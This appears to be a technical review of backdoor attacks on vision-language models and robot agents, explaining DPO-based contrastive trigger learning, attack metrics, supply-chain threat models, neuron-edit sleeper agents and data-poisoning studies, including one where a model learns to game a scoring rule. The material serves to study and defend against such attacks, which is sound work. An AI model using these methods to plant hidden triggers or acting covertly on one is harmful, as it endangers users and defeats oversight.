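# Backdoor attacks on vision-language models through preference-based fine-tuning

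## Vision-language models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, which may describe a photograph, answer a question about it or specify an action for a robot. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker puts into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a patch of pixels or an object in the scene. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary tasks is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

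Most backdoor attacks on VLMs have used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given answers. A newer approach borrows from preference learning, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers in each training example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common preference-learning method. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of DPO to VLMs that control simulated household robots, using pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the trigger is present. Attackers can also poison preference data that someone else uses to train a model.

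### From image to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each summarising a small patch of the image. A connector converts those vectors into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the text and writes the answer.

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, is a typical case. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its connector as a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, a vector of the same length as those for pieces of text. An image that yields 1,024 features therefore reaches the language model as 256 tokens. The language model then treats these much like text tokens. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding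 of any other token. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it can draw on the image, the question and what it has written so far.

Qwen3-VL also sends features from three depths of the vision encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but it still inserts visual tokens into the stream of text tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains.

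This layout affects backdoors in two ways. First, the language model receives a knife or a red balloon only as vectors that change with the angle and the light, so a visual trigger has to remain recognizable in those vectors. Second, an attacker can target more than one component. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that tampers with only the vision encoder. Developers reuse the same encoders in many VLMs, so a compromised encoder affects every VLM that uses it, even if the language models are unaltered.

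### From answer to action

A VLM becomes an agent when a program puts it in a loop and treats its text as a command. Zhan and colleagues write one step of that loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, h_t, v_t).$$

Here $q$ is the user's instruction, which stays fixed; $v_t$ is the robot's camera image at step $t$; and $h_t$ is a text record of earlier actions and the feedback on them (for instance, "the last action failed"). The model, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible reply. The program extracts one action $a_t$ from the reply, the robot carries it out, and the loop repeats with a new camera frame.

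Zhan and colleagues give the model only the current frame as visual input because VLMs at the time struggled to reason over long series of images. This matters for an attack that takes several steps. Once the robot turns away from the trigger object, the object is no longer in the image, and the model can tell that an attack is under way only from the text record.

### What fine-tuning changes

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them. In SFT on agent data, each example consists of an instruction, a history, an image and the action that the model ought to take. Training looks for weights that make those actions as probable as possible:

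$$\max_\theta \sum_{(q,h,v,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, h, v).$$

This formula is the same for good and harmful actions. If some of the examples show a robot misbehaving whenever a vase is in view, the model learns to do that in the same way it learns to tidy.

SFT is also routine for VLMs. The Qwen Team first trained only the connector of Qwen3-VL, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together, and began the final round of training with SFT. Companies that adapt the finished model to their own robots or documents repeat SFT on a smaller scale.

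Many of them use a cheaper form of it called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning may alter every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers for the correction, about 0.4% as many. The owner can keep this adapter as a small separate file or add it into $W$, which leaves the model's size and shape unchanged.

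LoRA limits the kind of change that training can make to each matrix, but not what the change is for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests of a backdoor scanner on language models in which the researchers had planted backdoors, and the fine-tuning methods covered included LoRA.

### What counts as a backdoor

Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, state the definition as two conditions:

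$$f_\theta(x, q) = s, \qquad f_\theta(G(x,\tau), q) = s^{*}.$$

The model $f_\theta$ receives an image $x$ and a question $q$. On the clean image, it gives the normal answer $s$. When the function $G$ inserts the trigger $\tau$ into the image, the model instead gives $s^{*}$, an answer that contains what the attacker wants. A backdoor needs both behaviours, because users would quickly reject a model that always gave $s^{*}$.

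For agents, Zhan and colleagues also specify when the behavior changes. Ideally, a backdoored agent follows a benign policy until the first frame in which the trigger is visible, then follows the attacker's policy from that frame on, whether or not the trigger stays in sight. Real models meet each of these conditions only some of the time.

Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that is stored in its weights, which are large tables of numbers. Model files should still be scanned for hidden programs, but a malware scanner won't find this kind of backdoor because it involves no malicious code.

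Other things can make a model misbehave, and they are easy to confuse with backdoors because the visible result may be identical. For example, a robot whose owner tells it to clean the room might put a knife on the sofa because of a backdoor or for another reason.

In the case Zhan and colleagues imagine, the robot has a backdoor. It cleans properly until the knife comes into view, then carries out a plan that somebody trained into it. With an adversarial image, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model. They might compute a pattern, print it as a sticker and put it on the sofa so that a model without a backdoor mistakes the sofa for a kitchen drawer. In a jailbreak, the model recognises everything correctly, but a user words the request so that the model drops the safety rules it has learned. The model may also have confused a knife with a television remote without any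 attack.

A useful test, at least in thought, is to replace the suspect model with the untampered original and keep everything else the same. The backdoor behaviour should disappear, but the sticker and the clever wording may well still work. Ordinary confusion has no dependable cue. The categories overlap; for example, Jain and colleagues file one attack under two headings because it trains in a backdoor whose effect is a jailbreak. Attacks on training are the smallest of their four families, with 11 of the 65 studies they characterise in detail.

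### Who can plant one

How much an attacker can do depends on where they stand in the supply chain.

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights, has the most freedom. This attacker chooses the data, the training objective and the final weights, and only has to make the model attractive to users. Tran and Nguyen assume an attacker who controls everything except the private data on which users may later fine-tune the model. By their estimate, fine-tuning a large VLM takes hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours, and many organisations therefore depend on models that others have prepared. In Zhan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker uploads the model to a public hub such as Hugging Face as an ordinary fine-tuned version, and users adopt it because it does well on standard tasks.

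An attacker who only contributes training data has much less control. The attacker never handles the weights, and the developer chooses the base model and the objective, mixes the contribution with other data and may filter it. Even so, Jain and colleagues report that Shadowcast, a 2024 attack, changed the behaviour of VLMs with a small number of image–text pairs that looked normal, and that the effect carried over to other architectures. Shadowcast has no trigger in the strict sense, since it alters the answers to ordinary images, but it shows that an attacker can change a model's behaviour through data alone, and preference data provides the same opportunity.

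A customer of a provider's fine-tuning service supplies all the examples but cannot inspect or edit the weights, and can use only the training methods the provider offers. The provider can also inspect the data before training. Zhan and colleagues include attackers in this position so that their threat model covers closed models, and GPT-4o is one of the three models they test. Their scenario in which the attacker publishes the checkpoint fits this case less well, because a model tuned through such a service normally stays on the provider's servers. The attacker would have to reach victims through an application built on the model.

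Two Microsoft reports from November 2026 help show how realistic these attacks are, though both concern agents that run commands, not VLMs. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents act against their users, up to remote code execution, where the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine.

The other report describes a technique named Lazarus that needs no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises how an edit to fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and repurposed them to detect a trigger and make the model output a command. The attacker needs write access to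 the stored weights. A hijacked account or a compromised storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

The evidence for the supply-chain risk therefore comes from demonstrations, and for VLMs it comes partly from an analogy with coding agents. The analogy is fair because VLM developers get checkpoints and training datasets in much the same way as the makers of coding agents do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists both as parts of an agent's supply chain.

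### Measuring a backdoor

Papers in this literature often report four measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of trigger-free test cases in which the backdoor activates anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free cases that the model handles correctly. For an agent, this is usually the share of tasks it completes. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. It matters most to an attacker who can only contribute data, since an attacker who publishes a checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like.

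Attack success rate (ASR) gets most of the attention, but it can be very misleading on its own. In the invented counts below, each model is tested on 100 scenes with the trigger and 100 without. For simplicity, every activation counts as a successful attack.

| Model | Activations with trigger | Activations without trigger | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
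| B | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 95% | 80% |
| C | 80 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 80% | 2% |

Model A has the highest ASR, although the trigger has no effect on it and it has no backdoor under the two conditions. Model B would be detected within minutes. Only model C behaves like a switch, and it has the lowest ASR. Model B is a realistic case, since Zhan and colleagues found false activations on up to 80% of trigger-free inputs when they used plain SFT.

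Even an FTR of 2% can be a problem for the attacker, because triggers are rare and false activations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose model C works in 1,000 rooms, ten of which contain the trigger. It would activate correctly in about eight rooms and falsely in about 20. An agent also sees many frames in each task. If each frame carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one false activation in 30 frames would be about 45%.

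Clean accuracy reveals only some of these failures. A model can score well on a clean test set that contains nothing resembling the trigger, even if anything similar would activate the backdoor. Comparing ASR between studies is also risky because the attacks' goals differ so much. For an attack on image captions, success can mean that a planted phrase appears in the text. In BEAT, the agent has to carry out a plan that averages nine steps after activation, so an ASR of 80% is a considerable achievement.

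### From pixel patches to captions

Research on visual backdoors began with image classifiers. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, in which the trigger was a fixed pattern of pixels, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture. Another group used a pair of glasses on a face in the same year. A classifier can only output a wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. VLMs produce free text, but the first attacks on them made little use of this. TrojVLM (2024) makes a model insert a predetermined phrase into an otherwise sensible description when a patch is present, and VLOOD (2025) does much the same with training data that differs from the model's original data. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, presents both as ways to plant a backdoor without access to the original training data. Tran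 and Nguyen measured an ASR of 98.2% for TrojVLM and 93.2% for VLOOD, but the rates fell to 1.8% and 2.9% when they filtered out words that did not fit their sentence. A fixed phrase is thus easy to teach by supervised training but also easy to detect. Around the same time other researchers moved from patches to physical objects, such as a red balloon in a driving scene, but the attack still consisted of a single bad output. Training a backdoor is more demanding when an agent has to recognise an object from any angle and then act on it for many steps.

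## How preference optimisation works, with and without images

SFT gives a model answers to copy but no answers to avoid. If a VLM describes a photograph of a desk and adds a lamp that isn't there, training on more correct descriptions discourages the mistake only indirectly. A preference pair targets the mistake directly because it contains both a preferred answer (the accurate description) and a rejected answer (the description with the lamp) for the same input.

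People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason developers adopted preference data for translation, summarisation and following instructions. With VLMs, developers have usually used it to reduce hallucination, the description of things that are not in the image. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists one model for which about 1,400 pairs with human feedback cut the share of descriptions mentioning absent objects from 53.0% to 8.5%. Other developers use a stronger model, rather than people, to judge the answers.

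Safety training works the same way. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took text conversations in which people had ranked two replies for harmlessness, and replaced part of each request with a picture. Preference training on these pairs raised the share of safe replies given by LLaVA, an open VLM, from 61% to 82%.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

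Before DPO, developers usually learned from preferences in two steps. They trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

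Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to input $x$, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when $y_w$ scores 2 points higher.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

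The second term penalises the trained model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually taken after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from.

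Rafailov and colleagues started from the known exact solution of this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$, the partition function, rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

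$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

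The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all preference pairs in the training data. The fraction is an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and its logarithm, $\rho_\theta$, is the answer's log-ratio. This method uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, although many developers still use reinforcement learning, including a form that scores each answer relative to a group of others.

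Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.693. Later, the preferred answer's log-ratio rises to 2, which makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely as at the start. The rejected answer's log-ratio falls to −3, which reduces its probability to about a twentieth of its original value. The margin between the log-ratios is now 5, which $\beta$ scales to 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474.

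The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, shows how hard each pair pulls. For a pair with margin $\Delta$ it is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ weights each pair by the probability of the wrong ranking under the model's implied rewards. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 in the example and less than 0.01 at a margin of 50. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round by 20, the weight is 0.88, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

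With a small $\beta$, the weight shrinks slowly. In the example, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the pair still has three quarters of its initial weight.

### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.474, but the preferred answer is then only 37% as likely as it was before training. Both answers have lost probability, so some third answer must have become more likely.

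In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector with the model's internal state. "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, so lowering the score of one tends to lower the score of the other. Training also shifts the internal state along the difference between the two vectors. Much of what the words share cancels out in that difference, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. The same effect can undo safety training.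 When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The logarithm adds to the problem because it is steepest near zero, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains. This makes the loss very sensitive to the probability of a rejected answer that is already unlikely, and that answer can come to dominate training. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises work on a related "squeezing effect", in which the displaced probability goes to the answer the model already favoured most. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on training examples.

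For an agent, a gain by some third answer could mean a command that the robot can't carry out. A common safeguard is to add a term that depends on the preferred answer alone. It can be the ordinary SFT loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, or the anchor that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, introduced for VLMs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

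Here $\rho_\theta(x,y_w)$ is again the preferred answer's log-ratio, and the constant $\delta$ is normally zero. With $\delta = 0$, the anchor's loss is 0.598 when the preferred answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.744 when it is −1, so the anchor separates the two cases that DPO treats as equal.

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed the components of their VLM training method one at a time. Removing the anchor lowered the average benchmark score the most, from 63.35 to 61.15. However, adding a likelihood term is not always the best fix. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing pairs whose two answers had very similar internal representations than by adding an SFT term.

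### Learning the text and ignoring the image

In principle, DPO needs almost no change for a VLM. The input $x$ becomes an image $m$ and a question $q$. Wang and colleagues tested whether the image affects what the model learns. They trained Bunny, a VLM with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

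They call the problem unconditional preference: the model learns which text is preferred, whatever the image shows. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, express it by splitting the model's preference into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{from the text}} + \underbrace{\Delta_m}_{\text{added by the image}}.$$

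DPO trains the model to widen the margin between preferred and rejected answers, whether or not the gain depends on the image. If preferred answers tend to be more cautious, for example, the model can improve on many pairs at once by becoming more cautious. To increase the part of the margin that depends on the image, it has to use the details of each image.

Two other measurements support this. Feng and colleagues found that LLaVA's internal representations of original images largely overlapped with those of copies lacking the key content, and that DPO did little to separate them. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2025) reports that after preference training on text alone, severe noise changed the model's performance by only 9% in a test on 100 images.

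The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, mDPO, adds a comparison between images. The answer stays the same, and the original image $m_w$ competes with a copy $m_l$ that has lost some of its content:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

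If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the margin is zero and this loss stays at 0.693. Training therefore can't lower the loss just by making certain phrases more likely regardless of the image. The full mDPO objective is the sum of the DPO loss, the image comparison and the anchor.

The table gives the results for Bunny. MMHalBench scores run from zero to six. The last column comes from Object HalBench, in which models describe images in detail.

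| Training | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations | Descriptions with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| mDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison contributes more than the anchor, but the two together do much better than either alone. The clearest gain came on questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. On another benchmark, however, the share of real objects that Bunny's descriptions covered fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

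### Successors to mDPO

The image comparison looks like DPO, but the derivation no longer holds. The partition function cancels in DPO because both answers share an input. In mDPO the inputs differ, and Liu and colleagues show that a term is left over:

$$c = \beta \log Z(m_w,q) - \beta \log Z(m_l,q).$$

This term doesn't change as the model learns. Leaving it out gives some pairs too much weight and others too little, but the direction of the update for any one pair stays the same. The error is therefore milder than "theoretically inconsistent", a common phrase in this literature, might suggest. It may still lower performance. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, training that swaps the images scored 1.97 points lower than plain DPO with one set of images and 0.56 points lower with another.

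SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids the leftover term by giving the second image its own correct answer. Let $y$ be right for image $m$ and $y'$ right for a similar image $m'$, and write $\hat r$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The central part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big).$$

Each comparison stays within one image, so the partition functions cancel, and the preferred answer flips when the image changes.

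The results depend on the benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the same training data, accuracy on AMBER, a benchmark with questions about objects, attributes and relations, was 71.3% for DPO, 80.6% for mDPO and 82.6% for SymMPO. On Object HalBench, plain DPO did best. Only 12.9% of its descriptions mentioned absent objects, against 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues blame their automatically generated captions, which contain little fine detail, but plain DPO learned from the same captions. Shorter descriptions may be part of the explanation, because a model that mentions fewer objects also mentions fewer absent ones. Feng and colleagues point out that the benchmark's standard measure doesn't penalise short answers.

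Later work suggests that the choice of images matters at least as much as the loss. If the second image differs in lighting, style and background, a model can tell the two apart without looking at the relevant object. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) therefore used image–text pairs with minimal differences. Deng and colleagues went further and edited a single detail of the original image. Replacing synthetic images with these edits improved the average score of every training method on both VLMs they tested. On one of them, LLaVA-OneVision, the edited images raised plain DPO from 64.97 to 66.08. Their own method, which shows the model both images at once and adds an instruction about which one to answer for, scored highest with the same images, at 66.82.

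The image comparison works better alongside the answer comparison than in place of it. When Feng and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with reworked versions of both losses, the model scored 3.02 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.44 and 2.81 when they used only one of the two.

Plain DPO still has trouble balancing text and images in newer models. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examines questions for which a passage given as text conflicts with one shown as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever passage came second. DPO slightly reduced this preference when the image came second but strengthened it when the text did. After DPO, the model followed misleading images less often overall, but it did not weigh the two sources more evenly.

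### Answer contrast and image contrast

An answer contrast pairs one photograph with two answers. If the photograph shows a table with a cup on it and the question is what is on the table, "a cup" is preferred to "a cup and a knife". A model can satisfy this pair by never mentioning knives. An image contrast adds a second photograph of the same table with a knife beside the cup. It can keep the answer "a cup" and favour the first photograph, as in mDPO, or reverse the preferred answer for the second, as in SymMPO.

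With the reversed answers, ignoring the image gains the model nothing. If its log-ratios are the same for both photographs, a margin of $d$ on the first becomes $-d$ on the second, and the combined loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta d) - \log \sigma(-\beta d).$$

This is never lower than 1.386, twice the starting value of 0.693. The model can do better only if the knife changes its answer.

A backdoor needs the same kind of dependence on the image. Preference pairs only from scenes with the trigger can teach an agent to prefer the attacker's action, but the agent could also satisfy them by taking that action in every scene. Matched scenes without the trigger, in which the normal action is preferred, rule out that solution. BEAT uses this kind of image contrast in its paired scenes, and Zhan and colleagues call training on them contrastive trigger learning (CTL).

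## Why a trigger is hard to learn precisely, and what matched clean examples add

Suppose an attacker trains a household robot on scenes in which the owner asks it to tidy the kitchen, a knife lies on the counter and the recorded action is harmful. The attacker wants the robot to learn the rule "misbehave when a knife is in view". But if the task and the knife always appear together, the rule "misbehave when tidying kitchens" fits the poisoned examples just as well.

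A robot that learns the kitchen as its trigger instead of the knife will misbehave in kitchens without a knife, and these false activations raise its FTR. It will also behave normally when a knife is in the living room, and these missed activations lower its ASR. A test that uses only kitchens with knives would not reveal either error. Missed activations can also have a simpler cause, since the model may fail to recognise the knife.

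Matched scenes without the knife teach the model that the trigger is the knife rather than something else in the scene. How much an attack needs them depends on the trigger, the amount of poisoned data, and the ordinary data mixed in with it.

### Visual triggers under supervised training

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of backdoor attacks that use data poisoning and SFT. It covers five attack goals and fine-tunes two open VLMs on about 20,000 ordinary examples plus a small number of poisoned ones. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for one of the VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The trigger was either a single word in the question or a small patch in the image.

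| Attacker's goal | Word, 1% poison | Patch, 1% poison | Patch, 5% poison | Patch, 5% poison, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Add a planted phrase | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 99.7 | 32.3 | 97.1 | 99.6 |
| Call a car a banana | 73.0 | 17.1 | 64.8 | 82.3 |
| Describe the Mona Lisa instead of the image | 98.4 | 0.6 | 59.5 | 93.6 |

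At a poison rate of 1%, the trigger word worked almost every time for four of the goals, while the patch mostly failed. The patch had even less effect than its column implies, because the model also misbehaved without it. The model complied with 26.1% of harmful requests when there was no patch, so the patch added only about six percentage points. It also called cars bananas in 11.2% of cases without the patch, which it never did before fine-tuning. This shows the attribution problem in an actual VLM, since the model had learned to say "banana" but largely in response to cars.

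At 5%, the patch became a working trigger for all five goals, and false activations stayed below 1%. LoRA gave no protection. The ASR was higher in every row with LoRA than with full fine-tuning of the same components, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one point. The exception was LoRA extended to the vision encoder, where the banana attack succeeded in only 21.1% of cases with the patch and activated in 12.8% without it.

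False activation rates are low at 5% because, as *BackdoorVLM* points out, the ordinary training examples already show the model how to behave without the trigger. For the banana attack, the researchers also kept unaltered examples about cars, and for harmful requests they added refusals. Their SFT therefore included a good deal of contrast. Zhan and colleagues used trigger objects that vary far more in appearance than earlier triggers, and they designed CTL to make activation more precise.

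Some triggers in the benchmark combined a word and a patch, and the same problem arose between the two parts. Because they always appeared together in training, the model could learn to respond to either one. It learned to respond to the word, which in the refusal attack on LLaVA activated the backdoor in 100% of cases on its own, while the patch alone never did.

The researchers then added examples that contained only one part of the trigger and had the normal answer. For refusals, this worked quite well on the other VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Activation fell from 99.8% to 9.8% with the word alone, but only from 100% to 93.6% with the full trigger. On LLaVA, the same change reduced activation to 79.1% with the word alone and 81.7% with the full trigger. For harmful requests, the two rates fell to 19.7% and 24.0%. LLaVA had become less sensitive to the word without learning to require the patch.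 Under plain SFT, counterexamples can therefore suppress a backdoor instead of making its trigger more precise, although another attack in the benchmark reached 98.8% on LLaVA with the full trigger and 9.3% with the text part alone.

The task is harder with vision-language-action models, which output a robot arm's movements instead of text. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three such models by supervised training and tested them on four sets of simulated tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the arm carried out an entire sequence of movements that the researchers had chosen. The average ASR was 66.68% for a text trigger, 46.21% for an object in the scene and 58.40% for the two combined.

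Results varied widely around the averages. With OpenVLA, one of the three models, the object worked in 98.9% of cases on one set of tasks and in 5.3% on another. The text trigger worked every time on that second set, so the arm was able to perform the attacker's sequence, and the failures must have come from the visual trigger. Other low figures are harder to interpret. With SpatialVLA, the object worked in 7.2% of cases on the most varied set of tasks, but the model completed only 14.3% of its normal tasks there.

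Li and colleagues attribute the lower average for the two-part trigger to interaction between text and image during training. Raising the poison rate from 4% to 10% moved OpenVLA's average with that trigger only from 75.35% to 75.73%, so more poison did not dependably help. They report how often each model completed its normal tasks, but no FTR, so a false activation would look like any other failure.

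### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, although one would expect them to dilute it. In several experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), poisoned examples that did little or nothing on their own produced a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

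Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a text model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies containing nothing but numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued number lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

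A copy trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The poisoned examples alone still had no effect after the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the difference. Using 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%, and they were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

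They also varied the share of poisoned examples while keeping the total at 30,000. The rate was 0% with no poisoned examples, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% again when all were. The exact shape of this curve is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% poison was only 36.7% and the peak was at 35%.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, "Michael" asked for the name of a bird, and the answers were outdated names from an 1838 book. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. An automatic judge assigned these rates, and they are probably too high, because a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of 220 replies that the judge had accepted from a related set of runs.

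The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a scoring rule under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Under that prompt, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone and 15.7% after training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. Under an ordinary prompt, the share was 4.5% after training on the mixture, close to the untrained model's 4.3%.

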